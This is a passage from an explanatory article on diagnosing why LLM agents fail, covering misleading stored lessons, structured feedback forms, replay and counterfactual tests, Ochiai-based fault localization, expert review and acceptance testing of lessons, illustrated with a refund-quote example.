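To see how common this is, Lee and colleagues collected 355 failures on tasks that the agent had solved in all three attempts without lessons. The failures came from five methods of storing lessons, including their own. A language model compared each failed run with a successful one and looked for the reason they diverged.

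| Explanation | Failures |
|---|---|
| The agent followed a wrong lesson | 70 |
| It applied a valid lesson where it didn't belong | 41 |
| It misused a valid lesson | 45 |
| It followed one lesson and missed a better one | 28 |
| No link to any lesson | 171 |

In 184 cases (52%), the agent got into trouble by following a lesson. In 114 of those, the lesson was valid or the agent had a better one available, so deleting only false lessons would not fix most of these cases. A language model made these classifications, and agents sometimes fail tasks they normally solve, so the individual counts are approximate.

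As a remedy, Lee and colleagues propose WikiTrace, which links each lesson to a summary of the run it came from and to the full trace. They instruct the agent to open these before acting if a lesson lacks detail, conflicts with another lesson or comes from a failed run. They compared this agent with one that had the same lessons but no links and no instruction to check them. The agent without links failed 6.5% of the tasks that it could usually solve without lessons, and the agent with links failed 4.5%. The average score on all tasks was 87.0 without links and 90.2 with them.

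These improvements are modest, and some of the remaining failures are ordinary variation. When the researchers reran the agent without lessons, it failed 9.7% of the tasks it usually solved. But the links did seem to help the agent avoid bad advice in particular, since failures due to wrong or misplaced lessons fell from 26 to 13.

In the refund case, a link to the original run would let a later agent check the lesson's advice about arithmetic. The agent would find that the run had correctly calculated half of $240 as $120. If it had the current policy page open, it would also see that the earlier run had used a different refund rate, evidence the model that wrote the lesson may never have had. But if the search tool still finds only the old page, both runs will show a rate of 50%, and the agent will have no reason to doubt that rate.

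## How to test a diagnosis before the agent learns from it

If faulty arithmetic caused the $120 quote, correct arithmetic should give a different number. A developer can check this in a minute. Half of $240 is $120, so the operator's explanation must be wrong. Most explanations take longer to test, but developers can try to disprove each one before they turn it into a lesson or a training example.

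### Better questions on the feedback form

A comment box lets raters mix what they saw with what they suspect. Separate fields would keep the two apart. In the refund case, the operator's answers might look like this:

| Field | Operator's answer |
|---|---|
| What result did you expect? | $192 |
| Which step first looked wrong? | Step 7, the calculation |
| How confident are you about that step? | Low |

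The operator's guess is still wrong, but the developer now knows it is a guess. The expected result is probably the most useful answer, because nobody can count successful reruns in later tests without it.

Operators can answer the question about the first wrong step only if they can see the trace while rating the run. However, they may then blame a conspicuous but harmless event, such as the timeout at step 9. Developers can reduce this risk by asking for the expected result before showing the trace and by accepting "don't know" as an answer.

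Some evidence suggests that doubtful labels should be treated separately. Ma and colleagues reviewed 29 of the expert labels in Who&When and considered 14 of them uncertain. In seven of those 14 cases, they found no clear error at the labeled step. GPT-5 agreed with 53% of the other 15 labels but only 7% of the uncertain ones. However, outside reviewers judged the uncertainty in this study, and an operator's own confidence may be a worse guide.

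None of the studies described so far compares such a form with a plain comment box, so the case for it rests on reasoning about how comments go wrong. Zhou and colleagues had participants mark the first wrong step but didn't report how often the participants identified it correctly. A longer form may also discourage people from giving feedback, so a company might offer it only to operators and let customers keep using thumbs up or down.

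### Changing one step and running the agent again

A replay test applies the definition of a decisive error to a real run. The developer takes four steps:

1. Restore the agent's history and its environment to the moment before the suspected step.
2. Correct that step and leave everything before it unchanged.
3. Let the agent continue several times, and count the successes.
4. Repeat the process with the original step, as a control.

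In the refund run, having the agent read the current policy page at step 3 should produce far more correct quotes than the control, while redoing the multiplication at step 7 should make no difference. These results would be evidence that the old page, rather than the arithmetic, caused the wrong quote.

The control matters because agents sometimes succeed on a second try without any help. *ReplayRCA* measured this in a simulated retailer's back office, where small models had failed at jobs such as paying compensation for late deliveries. The researchers kept only the 62 failures that the models tended to repeat. When they restarted these runs at a random step and changed nothing, the agent still succeeded 27.7% of the time. A useless correction would therefore have had a fair chance of appearing to work if a developer reran the agent only once.

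The benchmark then tested the diagnoses of 13 models. Each model read the failed run and chose one step to correct and one replacement action. With corrections from the highest-scoring model, Grok 4.7, the agents succeeded 55.8% of the time, 51.3 percentage points above the matching controls. When another of the models, GPT-6 Luna, diagnosed the failures a second time, it chose the same step in only 74% of them, so a developer who repeats a diagnosis may get a different result.

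### DoVer

Ma and colleagues built a system called DoVer that automates this kind of test for teams of agents. They list a thumbs-down with a written comment as one situation in which developers need to debug an agent, but they tested DoVer on benchmark tasks.

DoVer splits a failed run into its separate attempts at the task, and a language model proposes which step in each attempt was faulty. The system then rewrites the plan or the instruction that the coordinating agent gave at that step, keeps the earlier steps, and reruns the agents from there three times. These reruns succeeded 17.6% of the time in the two harder sets of tasks, 27.5% in an easier set, and 49.0% on math problems in a different agent framework. Two comparison methods, which critique the final answer and let the system try to improve it, rescued none of the 26 failed runs in one of the harder sets.

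DoVer also uses the reruns to sort the diagnoses into four groups. A diagnosis is supported if at least two of the three reruns succeed. If fewer succeed but the agents followed the new instruction at least twice, the diagnosis is partly supported when they got appreciably closer to the solution and refuted when they didn't. All other diagnoses are inconclusive.

| Result of the test | AssistantBench (72 attempts) | GAIA, mixed difficulty (99) | GAIA, easiest level (63) |
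|---|---|---|---|
| Supported | 15.3% | 16.2% | 34.9% |
| Partly supported | 4.2% | 5.1% | 12.7% |
| Refuted | 13.9% | 21.2% | 23.8% |
| Inconclusive | 66.7% | 57.6% | 28.6% |

In one refuted diagnosis, the model blamed the web-browsing agent for failing to find a data file. DoVer told the agent to open the file, which it had already opened, and the run failed again. An agent could easily have stored a diagnosis like this as a lesson to look harder for files.

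The inconclusive results are frequent but can still be useful. In one, DoVer told the browsing agent to jump to the bottom of an article, but the agent had no tool for scrolling that far. After the researchers added one and improved the handling of PDF files, DoVer could repair three of the inconclusive cases. In the refund run, a developer might tell the agent to open the current policy page, only for the search tool to fail to find it. The developer would then learn much more about the search tool than about the agent's judgment.

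DoVer's rule for a supported diagnosis includes no control. If the agents would have recovered 27.7% of the time anyway, as in the random restarts, a useless correction would succeed in at least two of three reruns about 19% of the time. The recovery rate in DoVer's own tasks may be much lower, but without a control nobody can tell how many diagnoses were supported only by chance.

### Rerunning the whole task

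A simpler test is to give the agent the diagnosis and have it start the task again, but everything before the suspected step may also change. In *Repair or Resample?*, Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied 536 failed web tasks from three agent frameworks. When they reran a task from the beginning without any correction, the original failure recurred only 67.97% of the time. Yet none of the three rerun methods they tried solved more than 6.90% of the tasks within three attempts. The agents often avoided the original failure but failed in another way, so its disappearance doesn't show that anyone has repaired it.

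Luan and colleagues therefore recorded every response that the agents received from a model or a tool. To replay a run, their software restarts the agents and feeds them the recorded responses up to the chosen step, stopping if a request doesn't match the record. From that step on, the models and tools respond live. Making one targeted correction per run in this way repaired 20.15% of the failures. This is good evidence that correcting a particular step helps, but about four in five failures remained.

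Even this controlled replay, with the model at its least random setting, reproduced the original failure only 80.78% of the time. So developers need the control with this method too.

### Limits of replay

A replay that sends money or email needs an isolated copy of every system it touches, as Foundry's tests do. The developer also has to restore each copy to its state at the time of the run, which an ordinary trace doesn't record. Ma and colleagues couldn't use the published Who&When logs because the logs contain only the agents' messages, so they had to collect new failures and save the state at every step.

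Environments also change in ways that a saved copy may miss. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* describes a test with 24 saved states of a simulated environment in which tools sometimes failed at random. Five copies restored from the same state always behaved identically, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved state left out the position of the random-number generator that decided which tool calls would fail. Saving that position removed the differences.

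In that experiment the final outcomes matched, so a developer who looked only at success or failure would have missed the problem. The experiment used a fixed program in place of a language model, and it can't show how often such gaps would mislead a real diagnosis. Before testing any correction, a sensible precaution is to replay the run once without one and compare it step by step with the original record.

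Cost also limits this testing. Wang and colleagues, who built the RootSE benchmark, put the cost of one coding run at nearly a dollar. Testing a single hypothesis with ten corrected runs and ten controls could cost close to $20, although runs that start partway through are cheaper.

Developers can avoid much of the cost and danger by replaying one decision instead of the rest of the run. The method in *Beyond Skill Evolution* (2026) keeps the earlier steps fixed, edits what the model can see at one decision, and compares its choices with and without the edit. For the refund agent, a developer could show the model the current policy page at step 7 and see whether it multiplies by 80%. Nobody carries out the decision, so no money moves. But this test can't show whether the agent would have finished the task correctly.

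A successful replay also doesn't prove that the corrected step was the only cause. In one *ReplayRCA* run, an agent handled a customer's late-delivery claim but failed because the final email was missing something. Nine of the 13 models corrected the email at step 43, and the agent then succeeded in four or five of five continuations, compared with one in five for the control. Two other models had the agent look up a particular order at step 34, and it then succeeded in three of five continuations, compared with none for the control. Both corrections seem to work, but the evidence for the earlier one is weaker, because three successes randomly distributed among ten runs would all be in the corrected group one time in 12.

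A correction can even pass the test by supplying the answer. If a developer replaces the refund agent's last message with one that quotes $192, every replay will succeed, whatever caused the error. To test a diagnosis, the developer should correct only the suspected cause and leave the agent to work out the rest.

### Comparing many rated runs

Replay examines one failure at a time. A company with hundreds of rated runs can also look for what the failures have in common. Suppose operators have rated 200 refund runs and marked 46 as failures. A developer searches the traces for two possible causes, the outdated policy page and the calculator.

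| Item | Runs with the item | Failures among them | Failure rate with the item | Failure rate without it | Ochiai score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outdated policy page | 40 | 30 | 75% | 10% | 0.70 |
| Calculator | 150 | 36 | 24% | 20% | 0.43 |

The Ochiai score comes from software testing, where programmers use it to rank the parts of a program that might contain a bug:

score = failures with the item ÷ √(all failures × all runs with the item)

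The page scores 30 ÷ √(46 × 40), or 0.70, and the calculator scores 36 ÷ √(46 × 150), or 0.43. An item that appeared in every failure and in no successful run would score 1. The calculator appeared in more failures than the page, mostly because the agent uses it in three-quarters of all runs.

The method doesn't require anyone to guess the cause, so the comment about arithmetic can't distort the result. But the score measures association, and the page might not be causing the failures. Suppose 48 of the 200 requests were complicated and 36 of those failed, or 75%. The agent opened the old page for 40 of the complicated requests, and 30 of them failed. It didn't open the page for the other eight, and six of them failed. The failure rate is 75% with or without the page. The page would still score 0.70, only because the agent tends to open it when a request is complicated.

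The same problem occurs in real traces. The coding runs in *What Resolve Rate Hides* (2026) failed more often when the agent kept repeating searches, but harder tasks also had longer runs and more failures, so repeated searching may partly be a sign that the task was hard. Successful runs more often ended without a formal check, but this doesn't show that agents should stop checking their work.

An item can appear to cause failures only because it is common in the data. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* examines a collection of attacks on agents in which 84.9% of the successful attacks had reached the agent through responses from services it used. This doesn't show that services are especially dangerous, because 84.6% of the test tasks delivered their attacks that way. After adjustment for other differences, the odds of success were 1.15 times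 as high for services as for local sources, but the margin of error, from 0.63 to 2.02, was too wide to tell whether the route mattered.

Who rates the runs can also distort the scores. Suppose customers, rather than operators, had rated the 200 runs and had given a thumbs-up to 24 of the 30 failures that involved the old page. Suppose also that all 24 were in runs that used the calculator. The developer would then see 22 failures, six with the page and 12 with the calculator. The page's score would fall to 0.20 and the calculator's to 0.21, so the developer would probably start with the calculator.

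Developers can reduce these distortions by comparing runs of similar difficulty and by having reviewers grade a random sample instead of relying on whoever chose to leave a rating. They can remove differences in difficulty by comparing repeated runs of the same task. *Who is Introducing the Failure?* (Ge, Xie and colleagues, 2025) reran each failed task in Who&When 20 times, used a language model to group equivalent actions, and ranked the actions by how strongly they were associated with failure.

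The ordinary Ochiai formula picked the labeled action in 21.74% of cases. A formula adapted to agents, which also considers how often an agent takes and repeats each action, raised this to 29.35%. The best method that had a model read the trace reached 19.68%, even with access to the correct answer to the task. These results may slightly favor the statistical methods, because the same kind of action can occur at several steps. A diagnosis also took about 105 minutes on average, nearly all of it spent rerunning the task and processing the logs. As with GRPO, comparing runs cannot identify a mistake that the agent makes in every run.

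Measuring association takes little computation and replay takes much more, so it makes sense to measure association first. *SkillSmith* (2026) does this for an agent's skills and tools. It ranks them by Ochiai score across a batch of runs, then changes the highest-ranked ones to test whether they caused the failures. If nothing stands out in the ranking, a model reads the complete runs instead. In the refund case, the scores would direct the developer to the policy page, and a few replays with the current page could then separate the page's effect from the difficulty of the requests.

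### Review by someone who knows the rules

Some diagnoses depend on facts that no trace contains, such as which refund policy is current. *Eliminate Agent Accuracy Loss with Long-Term Cortex Memory*, from the data company Snowflake, describes a way to bring in a person who knows those facts. Snowflake built a demonstration agent to answer questions about a retailer's sales, but withheld three business rules from it.

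A user asks how many orders there were in 2025. The agent answers 11,450 instead of the correct 10,891, because its total includes test orders. The user gives a thumbs-down and comments vaguely that the number seems too high. The system links this comment to the trace, which contains the question, the database query and its results. A language model uses the comment and trace to draft a case file, which lists test orders as the suspected cause. The draft includes a question about whether the count should exclude certain sales channels, but does not propose a rule. The person responsible for the data answers that orders marked "INTERNAL" are tests and approves a lesson to exclude them from every measure.

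The lesson then helped with a different question, about orders in the first half of 2026. The agent answered 5,734 without the lesson and correctly answered 5,451 with it. On 33 new questions, the three lessons raised accuracy from 48% to 100%.

This is a vendor's demonstration with synthetic data. The agent lacked only three rules, and the result is close to what one would expect once someone supplied them. The failures were also simple, each caused by a missing fact. Snowflake reports no test in which the user's comment was wrong or the reviewer approved a bad lesson.

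It still makes sense for the user to report a symptom, the model to find the relevant part of the trace, and the reviewer to supply a fact that neither of them had. For the refund run, if the model drafted the question "Is this the current refund policy?", whoever maintains the policy would give a useful answer. If it drafted the lesson "double-check the arithmetic", the same reviewer might well approve it as harmless. So the reviewer should see the evidence for the diagnosis, including the correct calculation, next to the proposed lesson.

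### Testing the lesson on other tasks

Even when a reviewer can judge that a lesson is true, it takes an experiment to find out whether it helps. An acceptance test runs the agent with and without the lesson on tasks other than those used to write the lesson. Suppose the refund agent can reach both policy pages but tends to open the old one. The table shows what it would quote if it followed each of four possible lessons exactly.

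| Lesson | The original $240 order ($192 due) | A new $100 order ($80 due) | A new $240 order after the policy changes to 70% ($168 due) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double-check the arithmetic | $120 | $50 | $120 |
| Quote $192 for the original order | $192 | $50 | $120 |
| Refund 80% of the order total | $192 | $80 | $192 |
| Use the most recent policy page | $192 | $80 | $168 |

Three of the lessons fix the original failure, but only one gets all three quotes right. A developer who retested only the original order couldn't tell which of the three to choose. The test should also include requests unrelated to refunds, to catch any lesson that does harm elsewhere.

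Small tests often miss harmful lessons. A lesson that makes one run in 20 fail would cause no failures in a 20-run test about 36% of the time. Developers therefore have reason to keep monitoring a lesson's effects after they accept it.

Developers can more easily find out why a repair failed if each lesson has a record of where it came from. WikiTrace's links serve a similar purpose for agents, letting them look up the run behind a lesson. Ge, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Trajectory-Guided Fault Localization for Agent Skill Evolution*, built a system that keeps such records while it revises the written skills of coding agents. It runs each practice task several times, finds the actions most associated with failure, and traces them to the passages of guidance the agent had read beforehand. It stores the suspicious action, the passage it decided to edit, and the reason for connecting them.

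If the failure returns after an edit, these records help show whether the edit was in the wrong place or in the right place but too weak. Ge and colleagues ran the final test on tasks they had kept out of the revision process. On one software benchmark, the revised skills increased the share of tasks the agent solved at least once in three attempts by a relative 15.84%, and the share it solved all three times by a relative 30.03%. An outside team that develops software for AI chips accepted six of the system's proposed revisions. The gains come from the whole process, so they don't show how much the records contributed.

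The record for the refund lesson could contain the run, the operator's three answers, the replay results and the version of the policy page. When the company takes the old page down, a developer could then find and retest every lesson that depends on it.

Developers can also check whether a lesson does anything by withholding it from a random half of the runs. Counting successes with the lesson isn't enough, since some of those runs would have succeeded anyway. If the agent does about as well without the lesson, it probably isn't helping, and the developer can delete it and reopen the diagnosis. The developer should count correct refunds rather than ratings, since customers may be content with the wrong amount.

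Testing a lesson takes many runs when its effect is small. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 90% to 95%, at the usual 5% significance level, a developer needs about 430 runs with the lesson and 430 without it. A company that handles 200 refunds a week would wait about a month for a result, and if the lesson is good, half of its customers would go without it during that time.
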